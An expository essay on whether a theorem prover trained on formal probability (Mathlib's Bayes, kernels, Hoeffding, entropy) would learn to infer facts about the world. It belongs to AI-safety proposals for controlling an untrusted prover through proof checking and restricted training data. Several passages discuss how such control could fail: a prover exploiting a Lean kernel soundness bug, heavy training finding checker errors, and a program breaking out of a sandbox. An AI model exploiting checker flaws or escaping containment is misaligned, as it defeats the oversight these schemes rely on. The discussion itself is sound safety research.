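# Does a theorem prover trained on probability theory learn to infer facts about the world?

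## The question, and the basic ideas of probability and proof

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. The proofs are formal, meaning that each one is a string of symbols that begins with axioms and proceeds by fixed rules, without relying on a reader's judgment. This allows a separate, much smaller program, the proof checker, to accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The prover, today usually a neural network combined with some search, can therefore use any method to find a proof, including guessing. In Lean, the proof language used in much of the current work, the core of the checker is called the kernel.

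Several writers on AI safety see this arrangement as a way to get useful work from a very capable AI system without having to trust it. Some would go further and train the prover only on formal mathematics, so that it learns the consequences of axioms but has no world knowledge, meaning facts about the physical world, people or institutions. Probability theory complicates that plan because it is both a branch of mathematics and the standard account of how to learn about an uncertain environment from data. The question is whether a prover trained on it picks up a method of inference that would work on the world, and on other agents, if it ever received data about them.

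### Checking in place of trust

Finding a formal proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point to a checker for the Metamath system that is written in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They conclude that people can validate a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it, and they want to control AIs by requiring them to supply a proof of safety before they act. Research on guaranteed safe AI shares this idea.

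For an ordinary theorem, Lean leaves people much less to check. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very short statement and a proof of hundreds of pages. Lean's kernel checks the proof, and a person has to judge only whether the Lean statement means the same as the familiar one.

That judgement can be wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a kinetic theory formalization in which Lean accepted a statement that was only trivially true, because one class of objects in it contained nothing but the zero function. Human reviewers caught the problem. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the general rule that a proof assistant certifies a theorem only relative to its formal statement, its dependencies and its kernel. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this rule to safety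 proofs, which, like other proofs, need a sound checker, a sound theory and adequate definitions.

The kernel can be wrong too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. According to the Lean developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited an error in how the kernel handles nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, treat the episode as evidence that formal proof only moves the need for trust into layers of software, and add that an independent checker, Nanoda, also missed the error. The quick repair weakens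 their argument somewhat. But heavy training to get strings past a checker is the sort of process that would find such errors, so a checker for an untrusted prover has to meet a higher standard than one for honest mathematicians.

### Keeping the prover ignorant

Even a perfect checker examines only outputs. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the kernel accepts all of them, including (in principle) one that a system chose for its effect on the reader. The second half of the proposal is therefore to give the prover nothing from which it could learn about its readers.

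A forum post, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, works this out in some detail. People type in only definitions, defining a gradient in terms of limits, limits in terms of real numbers, and so on back to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The model trains on random well-formed statements, which it tries to prove or disprove. Later, people add definitions for computer programs, so that "Will program X do Y?" becomes a mathematical question. They then ask for small programs about which the model can prove many short theorems, hoping to learn something about AI design. The case for safety is that such a model has little information about human psychology, quantum physics or its own processor, and that training gives it almost no reward for working out who is asking the questions. However, the author warns, in capital letters, against running the programs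 it produces.

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, shows where people disagree about this. One side held that an agent that thinks only about mathematics need not know that there is a real world, since nobody can deduce that from first principles. One commenter suggested training it on no data at all, in the manner of MuZero, a program that learned games by playing against itself. The commenter asked whether anyone expected such an agent to derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, which say that there is a zero, that every number has a successor, and so on. Another commenter on the same side thought that adding computer code to the training set would make it harder to keep the agent from learning about the world, because details such as variable names carry clues, but that people could remove those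 details.

The other side worried about the computer and the people around it. Nobody knows how to secure a computer system against humans, let alone against something superhuman running on it, and a program could break out of a software sandbox without knowing about unrelated things such as snowboarding. Developers also interact with the system when they take measurements and log in to debug. A proof assistant that did anything important would have to help people understand its proofs, which takes much more communication than yes-or-no answers.

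Both points seem right. The Peano axioms hold whatever the physics, so we can't use their consequences to distinguish one physical world from another. But a running prover has information beyond the axioms, because it runs on particular hardware and receives tasks that particular people chose. Neither side asked how much a prover could learn from so little data, which depends on how good it is at inference.

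*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* raises a blunter objection, that a good theorem prover would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) anyway. If so, the choice of training data matters less than the proposal assumes. Recent results do not settle this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with machine-checked Lean proofs by DeMillo and Lipton's count. But these came from frontier neural networks, not from a prover that had seen only axioms.

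### Why probability is the hard case

Unlike most branches of mathematics, probability and statistics are about learning. A prover that becomes very good at group theory can reason well about symmetries, but that would not obviously help it find out about people. The theorems of probability and statistics concern how beliefs should change with data and how closely a sample resembles its source, and spam filters and drug trials use the same formulas as textbook exercises. So a training set with no facts about the world may still contain explicit instructions for finding them.

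These proposals would lose a lot by leaving out probability theory. *Using LLM's for AI foundation research*, a forum post that imagines a language model trained purely by self-play, rates the risk of such a model manipulating people as minimal. The mathematics it hopes the model will discover includes probability theory, expected utility maximization and logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted). The plan therefore calls for a prover that learns the theory of ideal reasoners but nothing about people. The post does identify one danger, that the search could return code for an unfriendly AI such as AIXI-tl, a computable version of an idealized agent that learns about an unknown environment while acting in it. That danger depends on what people do with the output, and is separate from how the subject matter affects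 the prover itself.

### Today's weather, inferred from tomorrow's

A very small example is enough to introduce the concepts. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, describes a place where good weather is followed by good weather the next day with probability 0.8, and bad weather by good with probability 0.4. Now add an observer who missed today's weather and, knowing nothing else, gives "today is good" a probability of 1/2. There are four possible two-day histories:

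| Today | Tomorrow | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | good | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| good | bad | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| bad | good | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| bad | bad | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

This table is a probability space. In general a probability space consists of a set of outcomes (the four histories), a collection of events, which are sets of outcomes, and a measure that gives each event a probability, with a total of 1. A random variable is a function that reads a value off each outcome. "Today's weather" is one random variable here and "tomorrow's weather" is another. (On infinite sets both definitions need technical conditions about which sets and functions qualify. With four outcomes, everything qualifies.)

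Tomorrow comes, and the weather is good. That rules out the second and fourth rows. The remaining rows have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the answer:

$$P(\text{today good} \mid \text{tomorrow good}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.4}{0.6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

This calculation uses Bayes' theorem. The 1/2 is the prior, the observer's belief before the data. The 0.8 and 0.4 are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the data under each hypothesis. The 2/3 is the posterior, the belief after the data. Bad weather tomorrow would have lowered the probability to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4.

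The posterior depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of $p$ instead of 1/2, the posterior after good weather is $2p/(1+p)$. If two observers see the same good weather and both do the arithmetic correctly, one who started at 0.9 ends up at about 0.95, and one who started at 0.1 ends up at only about 0.18.

### Theorems, procedures and what they need

The formula $2p/(1+p)$ is a theorem about inference, meaning a proved statement about how beliefs, samples or codes behave. Another such theorem is that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each is, equals the prior. In the weather example, the observer expects good weather tomorrow with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4, so the average is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 1/2, which is the prior. This holds for any prior and any likelihoods, so nobody can expect evidence to push a belief in a particular direction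 on average. A checker can verify all this without any weather existing, because the proof is the same if 0 and 1 replace "good" and "bad".

An inference procedure, by contrast, takes data and returns predictions or degrees of belief. A ten-line program that reads weather data and prints 2/3 or 1/4 as its forecast for tomorrow would be one, though it contains no proofs. A spam filter multiplies likelihoods without any representation of Bayes' theorem, and a prover could prove the theorem for every prior without ever updating on an observation.

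A procedure also needs inputs: a hypothesis class, a prior over that class, data, and bridge assumptions. The hypothesis class is the set of possible explanations among which the procedure chooses. In the example it has two members, today good and today bad, and no amount of data will add a third, such as snow. Bridge assumptions are claims, not themselves theorems, that tie the symbols to something real. The example assumes that "good" means sunshine in a certain town, that 0.8 and 0.4 are right for that town, and that the report of tomorrow's weather is accurate. If the true figures are 0.5 and 0.5, the posterior of 2/3 still follows from the model but is wrong about the town.

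People can supply these inputs to a prover without noticing. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* describes a prover that also answers requests of the form "find X such that X has property Y". One suggestion is to record a few hours of static and ask for a short program that outputs it. The request is purely mathematical, but the recording is data, the set of possible programs is a hypothesis class, and the preference for short programs acts as a prior. Another suggestion is to ask for the trading algorithm with the best returns on past financial data. Any profit next year would depend on the bridge assumption that the market will keep behaving as it did in that data, which no proof can provide. Commenters replied that many of the requests on the list are hard to specify formally, and that specifying them takes more than a theorem prover's skills. They are probably right about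 those requests, but the static request needs hardly any specification, and its difficulty lies entirely in searching for the program.

### What would count as inference machinery

Proving Bayes' theorem would not show that a prover can learn about the world. Proving that the posterior in the weather example is 2/3 would not show this either, because the exercise already contains the prior, the likelihoods and the observation.

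But any prover that learns already has some inference procedure. Even the agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024), which starts from axioms and a randomly initialized network, learns a value function to guide its search for proofs. This function makes predictions from experience, but they are predictions about proofs. We use "inference machinery" in a stronger sense, to mean an inference procedure that a trained system contains and can use on data unlike its training data.

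A direct test might use three copies of one untrained network. The first would be trained on formal mathematics that includes probability and statistics, the second on the same amount of algebra and number theory, and the third left untrained. The testers would then show all three long strings of G and B from Degenne's imaginary town and ask for the probability that the next letter is G. Since a prover outputs proofs and not forecasts, they would have to replace its last few layers and briefly train the new ones, as *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI* suggests for giving its model a new task. Good forecasts would approach 0.8 after a G and 0.4 after a B as the string gets longer.

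Comparing the networks matters more than any raw score, because the brief retraining teaches every network something. If the first network needs fewer letters than the second, training on probability explains the difference. If those two do equally well and both do better than the untrained one, formal mathematics in general helps with inference, and removing probability from the training set would not make the prover safer in this respect. Testing for inference about other agents would require strings that record somebody's choices instead of the weather.

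A network that passed would learn about towns and people faster once it had data, though passing would not give it any facts about them. That alone would weaken the argument that a prover is safe because it was never given information about the world. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so for now the evidence has to come from work done for other reasons.

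## Bayes' theorem in the Lean library Mathlib

The main source of probability theory for a prover that works in Lean is Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proofs on which most Lean mathematics builds. A network trained on formal probability would learn to imitate Mathlib's entries, so they are good evidence of how much its training data would cover inference. The probability entries go back to Andrei Kolmogorov's 62-page book *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1933), which contains axioms for probability and, separately, two pages of remarks on applying them.

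### Kolmogorov's axioms

Kolmogorov began with a set $E$ of possible outcomes and a collection of subsets of $E$, the events. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, list his six axioms. By the first two, the collection contains $E$ and stays closed under the usual operations on sets. The other four concern the number $P(A)$ that belongs to each event $A$:

- $P(A)$ is never negative.
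- $P(E) = 1$.
- If $A$ and $B$ have no outcome in common, $P(A \cup B) = P(A) + P(B)$.
- If a sequence of events shrinks until no outcome is in all of them, their probabilities go to 0.

The result is the probability space from the previous section, and Mathlib defines it the same way. The last axiom matters only for infinite collections of events. Kolmogorov defended it only as a convenience, arguing that any process people can observe has finitely many events and that those with infinitely many are idealizations.

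He was right that observation can't settle whether the sixth axiom holds. In *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Vovk (2026) proves that without this axiom there is a probability measure under which an event has probability 0 on every trial but probability 1 of happening eventually. For any fixed number of trials, this measure gives the same predictions as the ordinary model, in which the event never happens, so no record of a fixed length could favour one model over the other. A prover therefore doesn't learn anything about its surroundings by assuming the sixth axiom.

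None of the axioms in the list mentions chance, either. If $E$ is a stick one metre long and an event is a set of points on it, length satisfies the same axioms. Hugo Steinhaus proved in 1923 that the theory of an endless series of fair coin flips has the same structure as the theory of length on the interval from 0 to 1. Émile Borel's strong law of large numbers, by which the share of heads tends to one half, is therefore also a theorem about binary digits. The numbers in the interval whose share of ones does not tend to one half have total length zero. Felix Hausdorff's 1914 textbook presented the law in this form. Evgeny Slutsky even proposed in 1922 to replace the word "probability" with "valence" in the mathematical theory. A prover could learn the subject as a collection of facts about the sizes of sets.

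### Cournot's principle

This separation was new. In the sixth of his open problems of 1900, David Hilbert called for axioms, modeled on those of geometry, for the parts of physics in which mathematics already played a large role, particularly probability and mechanics. So he counted probability among the physical sciences. Kolmogorov's axioms dealt with the mathematical half of the problem. He wrote the two pages on experience, which Shafer and Vovk translate in full, for the other half.

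In those pages he imagines circumstances that people can repeat without limit, such as flipping a coin twice. "Under certain conditions, that we will not go into further here", an event $A$ then has a number $P(A)$ with two properties:

- Principle A: if the circumstances recur many times, one can be practically certain that the share of cases in which $A$ happens will be close to $P(A)$.
- Principle B: if $P(A)$ is very small, one can be practically certain that $A$ will not happen on a single occasion.

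Principle B is a form of Cournot's principle. In 1843, Antoine-Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone standing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but so improbable that it never happens. He held that probability theory connects to real events only by treating such improbable events as impossible. Someone has to pick the event in advance, because every particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has probability $2^{-1000}$, yet one of them will occur. Someone also has to decide how improbable the event must be. Borel suggested one in a million for human affairs, $10^{-15}$ on the scale of the earth and $10^{-50}$ on the scale of the cosmos.

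Cournot's principle is a bridge assumption, as defined in the last section. A prover can derive from the axioms that an event has a probability of one in a million, but the further step, "so it will not happen", isn't a formula Lean could check.

Since the law of large numbers is a theorem, one might expect Principle A to follow from Principle B. Vovk works out what this takes. If the trials are independent with the same probability, the law in Kolmogorov's version bounds the chance that the observed share misses the true probability by more than $\epsilon$ in $n$ trials:

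$$\frac{P(A)\,(1-P(A))}{n\epsilon^2} \le \frac{1}{4n\epsilon^2}$$

When $n$ is large enough, this is very small, so Principle B, applied to the whole series as a single experiment, rules out a miss. The derivation therefore needs two assumptions about the world: that the series counts as a single experiment and that its trials are independent. Vovk favours the explanation that Kolmogorov still listed both principles because Principle A gives people a way to measure probabilities.

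If a prover later received data, I'd guess it would learn Cournot's principle more easily than Kolmogorov's unstated conditions. The principle fits in one sentence, and any system rewarded for good predictions has a reason to neglect very improbable outcomes. The conditions determine which events in the world have stable probabilities, and Kolmogorov gave no rule for identifying those events.

### Kernels

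Degenne, who contributed most of the relevant code, organized Mathlib's treatment of conditional probability around Markov kernels, whereas textbooks usually place all random variables on a single probability space. A Markov kernel assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. It is unrelated to the kernel that checks Lean's proofs. In the last section's weather example, $\kappa(\text{good})$ assigns probability 0.8 to good weather tomorrow, and $\kappa(\text{bad})$ assigns it 0.4.

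The rule must be measurable, which means that for each measurable set $B$ of outputs, the number $\kappa(x)(B)$ depends on $x$ in a way that permits integration. There is no consistent way to assign a length to every subset of the real line, so mathematicians assign lengths and probabilities only to a large family of well-behaved subsets, called the measurable sets. With two kinds of weather, the rule is automatically measurable, but on the real line the requirement accounts for a good deal of the roughly 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib devotes to kernels.

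Kernels combine in several ways. Composition runs one kernel after another and forgets the intermediate result:

$$(\eta \circ \kappa)(x)(C) = \int \eta(y)(C)\, d\kappa(x)(y)$$

Applying the weather kernel twice gives the probability of good weather two days after a good day, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. A probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs combines with a kernel $\kappa$ in the same way. If $\mu$ assigns probability 1/2 to each kind of weather today, $\kappa \circ \mu$ is the forecast for tomorrow, 0.6 good and 0.4 bad. The composition-product $\mu \otimes \kappa$ gives the joint distribution over both days, which is the last section's table of four two-day histories.

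### From a joint distribution to a conditional one

Conditioning goes the other way, from a joint distribution to a kernel. In the weather table, this took only one division, 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. But if temperature varies continuously and the observer learns tomorrow's exact noon temperature, the same division gives 0/0, because each exact value has probability zero.

The disintegration theorem solves this problem. Any probability distribution $\rho$ on pairs $(y, z)$ splits into the distribution $\rho_Y$ of $y$ and a Markov kernel $\eta$ that gives the distribution of $z$ for each $y$:

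$$\rho = \rho_Y \otimes \eta$$

The theorem requires the space of $z$ values to be "standard Borel". Finite sets, the real line and most spaces that applied mathematicians use are standard Borel. Mathlib also contains a stronger version for families of joint distributions, with a further condition that keeps $\eta$ measurable across the family.

In the temperature example, where $y$ is tomorrow's noon temperature and $z$ is today's weather, Degenne's proof runs as follows:

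1. Cut the temperature scale into finitely many intervals. For a temperature in interval $B$, take the probability that today is good and the temperature falls in $B$, and divide it by the probability that the temperature falls in $B$.
2. Cut the intervals into smaller ones, and repeat without end. Each temperature now has an infinite sequence of conditional probabilities.
3. Prove that the sequence is a martingale, meaning that the values on the parts of an interval average out to the value on the whole. If an interval with value 0.6 splits into two equally probable halves, their values could be 0.5 and 0.7, but not 0.7 and 0.8.
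4. Apply a martingale convergence theorem, which Kexing Ying and Degenne had already added to Mathlib. The sequence converges for almost every temperature, that is, for all temperatures outside a set of probability zero. (The code takes the limit superior, which exists even where the sequence does not converge.)
5. If $z$ is a real number instead of a kind of weather, do this for every event of the form "$z$ is at most $q$" with $q$ rational. The results fit together into a cumulative distribution function, which determines the whole distribution.

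Step 3 is an instance of the theorem that the average of the possible posteriors equals the prior. One can read the entire proof as an infinite series of Bayesian updates on increasingly precise readings of one thermometer. In this sense, training on Mathlib exposes a prover to the structure of learning in considerable detail. But every number in the series comes from a joint distribution given at the start. A meteorologist would have to estimate that distribution by counting days, a step the proof does not include.

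### The posterior and Bayes' theorem

With disintegration in place, the definition of the posterior takes one line of Lean:

`((μ ⊗ₘ κ).map Prod.swap).condKernel`

Here $\mu$ is the prior, a distribution over hypotheses $\theta$, and $\kappa$ gives the distribution of the data $x$ under each hypothesis. The line forms the joint distribution of hypothesis and data, swaps the two coordinates so that the data come first, and takes the conditional kernel. The result, which Degenne writes $\kappa^\dagger_\mu$, gives a distribution over hypotheses for each possible $x$.

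This definition doesn't mention Bayes' formula. Mathlib proves the formula afterwards, partly as a check that the definition is correct. It holds under a condition called absolute continuity: for almost every hypothesis $\theta$ under the prior, any set of data that has probability 0 under the overall forecast $\kappa \circ \mu$ must also have probability 0 under $\theta$. In symbols, $\kappa(\theta) \ll \kappa \circ \mu$. Then, for almost every $x$ and every set $A$ of hypotheses,

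$$\kappa^\dagger_\mu(x)(A) = \int_A \frac{d\kappa(\theta)}{d(\kappa \circ \mu)}(x)\; d\mu(\theta)$$

The fraction, a Radon–Nikodym derivative, is how many times more probable the data are under $\theta$ than under the overall forecast. In the weather example, good weather tomorrow has probability 0.8 if today is good and 0.6 overall, so the fraction is 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. Multiplying the prior of 1/2 by 4/3 gives a posterior of 2/3, as before.

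Absolute continuity holds automatically when there are only countably many hypotheses, but it can fail when there are more. Suppose the hypothesis is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the data are an exact reading of that number. Under the hypothesis 0.3, the reading is certain to be 0.3, while under the overall forecast a reading of exactly 0.3 has probability 0. The derivative doesn't exist, so the formula can't be applied. An observer who reads 0.3 should still be certain that the number is 0.3, and Mathlib's definition gives this answer for almost every reading. This is a good reason to define the posterior by disintegration and derive the formula later.

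According to Mathlib's documentation, the posterior is unique only up to a set of data that has probability zero. Suppose the possible reports of tomorrow's weather include "snow", with probability 0 after both good and bad days. The kernel $\kappa^\dagger_\mu$ still assigns some distribution over today's weather to a report of snow, but the defining property places no constraint on that distribution. If snow then falls on the real town, there is no reason to believe the posterior that the kernel gives. This matters for inference in an unfamiliar world, where events that the model ruled out are often the most important data.

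Another lemma, closer to practical use, covers an observer who has only a noisy report of the data. It shows that the observer can first infer the data from the report and then infer the hypothesis from the data. Suppose reports of tomorrow's weather are right 90% of the time. After a report of good weather, the probability that tomorrow really is good is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93. Weighting the two earlier posteriors by the probabilities of good and bad weather tomorrow, 0.93 × 2/3 + 0.07 × 1/4, gives a probability of about 0.64 that today is good. The last section treated the accuracy of the report as a bridge assumption. With this lemma, the formal model can include an unreliable source, but it needs a new assumption that the source is wrong 10% of the time.

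### What a prover practises on these lemmas

Mathlib's documentation includes the statement that the posteriors average out to the prior, written `(μ.bind κ).bind (posterior κ μ) = μ`. One proof uses the fact that composing a distribution with a kernel gives the second marginal of their composition-product. By the definition of the posterior, the composition-product of `μ.bind κ` and `posterior κ μ` is the joint distribution of `μ` and `κ` with its coordinates swapped. Its second marginal is therefore the first marginal of the original joint distribution, which is `μ`. At each step, the prover recognizes an expression, looks up a fact about it and rewrites it, without updating on any evidence.

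Much of the difficulty lies in details that a statistician would skip. Many equalities between kernels hold only almost everywhere, and the prover has to track which distribution "almost everywhere" refers to, since it is the distribution of the data in some lemmas and the prior in others. It also has to prove measurability repeatedly and match types, the labels by which Lean distinguishes kinds of object. For example, $((x, y), z)$ and $(x, (y, z))$ have different types, so even stating that the composition-product of three kernels is associative, as it is on paper, requires explicit conversions. Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, reports that Lean does not even automatically treat the space with index $n + 1 - 1$ as the space with index $n$.

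Degenne remarks that when two expressions built from kernels have the same type, they are often equal, and that this makes the proofs easier to write. He adds that this is a practical observation, not a mathematical truth. A neural prover could therefore get far in this part of the library by matching types, while learning very little about evidence.

What is known about the errors of current provers is consistent with this. The developers of the agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* found that its most common errors came from misidentifying or misusing Mathlib's theorems and tactics (commands that carry out proof steps). They gave it a search tool for the library, which helped, though less than repeated attempts with feedback from Lean and a memory of earlier failures. Their tests used 100 undergraduate competition problems, so they are only indirect evidence about probability.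 Still, knowing which lemma exists and under what name is clearly a large part of the job. (The names, such as "posterior", are also English words and might carry clues of their own.)

Mathlib's general lemmas give a prover little practice in choosing a prior or in turning observations into numbers, both of which inference requires. The lemmas hold for every $\mu$, so a prover never has to choose one prior over another and would gain nothing by doing so. A prover could also be trained on exercises with specific numbers, such as proving that the posterior in the weather example is 2/3. A million of these, each with different numbers, would give it heavy practice in the arithmetic of updating. I would therefore be more concerned about a training set that included such exercises than about one that included only the library.

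### Can anyone run the definition?

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof language, and it can run ordinary definitions, but Mathlib does not contain a working inference procedure that a prover could call. As of April 2026, Mathlib's documentation marks `posterior` as a `noncomputable def`, so Lean produces no executable code for it. Its construction depends on the limit superior of an infinite sequence of real numbers, which in general no program can find by inspecting finitely many terms.

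For finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, it would be easy to write a program that does run, something like the last section's ten-line program. Someone could then use Mathlib's theorem for countable sets of hypotheses to prove that the program agrees with `posterior` wherever the data have positive probability. Developers who asked a prover for "a program that provably computes this posterior" would get an inference procedure and a proof that it is correct. But the procedure would be in a file, and the people who ran it would supply the prior and the data. They still wouldn't know whether the network that wrote it had acquired inference machinery of its own.

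### Hoeffding's inequality

Statistics has the reverse problem from the weather example. The observer there knew how likely each outcome was and wanted to infer what had happened, while a pollster has the outcomes and wants the probability behind them. Mathlib contains one of the standard tools for this, Hoeffding's inequality. Degenne states it for sums of independent random variables that are sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma^2$, which roughly means that large values are no more common than under a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Restated for the average $\bar X$ of $n$ such variables, it bounds the chance that the average reaches a margin $\epsilon$ above 0:

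$$P(\bar X \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-n\epsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

To apply this to yes/no draws, count a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and subtract the true share so that the average is 0. Variables of this kind are sub-Gaussian with $\sigma^2 = 1/4$. The inequality then bounds the chance that the sample share is too high by $\epsilon$ or more, and the same argument covers shares that are too low. Adding the two gives

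$$P(|\text{sample share} - \text{true share}| \ge \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 1,000 draws and $\epsilon = 0.05$, Hoeffding's bound is $2e^{-5}$, about 1.3%. Kolmogorov's bound, $1/(4n\epsilon^2)$, gives 10% for the same sample. Guaranteeing that the chance of such a miss is at most Borel's one in a million takes 100 million draws with Kolmogorov's bound and 2,902 with Hoeffding's.

All of this depends on independence, which the weather in Degenne's town lacks. In the long run two thirds of the days there are good, but good days tend to follow good days. Suppose a visitor records the share of good days over 1,000 consecutive days. By a normal approximation, the chance that this share differs from two thirds by 0.05 or more is about 2.8%. That is over twice the inequality's maximum of 1.3%, which assumes independent days. For independent days with the same long-run share, the chance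 would be less than 0.1%.

In Lean, independence is an explicit hypothesis of the lemma, so a prover has to prove it to use the lemma. This is often easy within mathematics, because people can construct the variables to be independent. Marion's construction in Mathlib gives the joint distribution of any family of independent random variables, even an infinite one. No such proof can exist for a telephone poll. The pollster can randomize the numbers and test the answers for suspicious patterns, but the data alone can't prove independence, because any finite string of yeses and noes could have come from independent draws.

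Mathlib also has a much more general lemma for sums in which each variable may depend on the earlier ones, as long as it is sub-Gaussian given them. This lemma suits data that arrive in sequence, but the pollster would still have to assume the sub-Gaussian condition instead of proving it.

### What Lean's statistics still lacks

Formalized probability has grown quickly, but its coverage of statistics is thinner. Degenne reports that Mathlib has the definition of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, but only a few of its properties. He and Lorenzo Luccioli proved more of them in a separate project, and the Lean work on entropy also began outside the library. Other proof assistants had some results before Lean did. According to Marion, Johannes Hölzl had formalized a version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in Isabelle by 2017.

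The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is the result in Mathlib's probability library that comes closest to describing an agent in an environment. Given a sequence of kernels, each of which gives the distribution of the next state from the entire history so far, the theorem guarantees a unique distribution over infinite histories that agrees with all of them. Degenne's example is an algorithm that looks for the minimum of an unknown function by picking a point, getting a noisy measurement there, and using all its measurements so far to pick the next point. One kernel describes how the algorithm picks points, and another describes the measurements. Lean can therefore already express a learner that decides what to observe next, but the lemmas for reasoning about such a learner are less complete. When Degenne wrote, Mathlib could build the distribution of a Markov chain, a process in which the distribution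 of the next state depends only on the current one, but lacked the lemmas to derive that property from the construction. He calls this gap an obstacle to formalizing the sequential algorithms of machine learning.

De Finetti's theorem, which Degenne's account does not cover, bears more directly on where priors come from. It concerns an infinite sequence of yes/no observations in which the probability of any finite run depends only on how many yeses and noes it contains, not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that such a sequence behaves as if someone had drawn an unknown share from a prior and then made independent observations, each with that share as its probability of a yes. The prior thus follows from a symmetry in the observer's beliefs. Whether the symmetry is reasonable again depends on the world. It is not reasonable for the town, because after a good day, "good, then bad" has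 probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while "bad, then good" has probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The account also doesn't cover learning theory, which bounds how far a predictor's error on a sample can differ from its error on new cases from the same source. (Lean projects often start in their own repositories, as the work on entropy did, so someone may have formalized either subject elsewhere.) The simplest result of learning theory follows easily from Hoeffding's inequality. The proof takes $N$ candidate predictors chosen before seeing the data, applies the inequality to each and adds up the bounds. With $n$ examples, the chance that any predictor's error rate on the sample differs from its error rate on new cases by $\epsilon$ or more is then at most $2Ne^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For ten predictors, 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.05, this is about 13%. For a hundred predictors the bound exceeds 1 and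 is useless, but 2,000 examples bring it below 1%. A prover could probably derive this result from what Mathlib already has, but the proof works for any choice of predictors and doesn't supply them.

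## Entropy as a measure of uncertainty and as a tool of pure mathematics

Entropy measures how uncertain a random outcome is. Most of information theory, the study of compressing and transmitting data, depends on it. Mathematicians also use entropy to compare the sizes of sets, in problems where there are no data and nothing is uncertain. A prover could learn the same lemmas from either kind of work.

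### Entropy and wasted bits

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so heads carries 0.152 bits and tails, which is more surprising, carries 3.322. Entropy is the average:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x) = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin that always lands heads has 0 bits.

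Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a few requirements lead to this formula, and Reservoir's *Shannon Entropy Characterization in Lean* describes a formal proof. The measure must change continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and stay the same when the outcomes are renamed. If one choice is split into successive choices, the measure of the original choice must equal the weighted sum of the measures of the successive ones. These requirements don't refer to an observer, and any measure that meets them is a constant multiple of $H$, where the constant only sets the unit.

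Now suppose someone wants to store a long series of flips. A code for a fair coin uses one bit per flip. For the biased coin, a code for pairs of flips does better:

| Pair | Probability | Codeword |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 |

This code averages 1.29 bits per pair, or 0.645 per flip. Codes for longer groups can get arbitrarily close to 0.469 bits per flip, but no code that allows perfect recovery can average less.

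The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the waste from using a code for the wrong distribution $Q$ when the data come from $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.531 \text{ bits}$$

The divergence here is the difference between the fair-coin code's 1 bit and the entropy of 0.469 bits. It is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and infinite if $Q$ rules out something that can happen under $P$. For example, if $Q$ describes a town where it never snows, the ideal code for $Q$ has no codeword for snow, so it can't encode the weather in a town where it does snow.

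Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. In Lean, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification*, define it as the divergence between the joint distribution and what that distribution would be if the two variables were independent. An equivalent formula is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy of $X$ that remains after observing $Y$. In the weather example, the observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about today. Good weather tomorrow leaves a posterior of 2/3, with entropy 0.918, and bad weather leaves 1/4, with entropy 0.811. The average is 0.875, so tomorrow's weather provides about 0.125 bits about today's.

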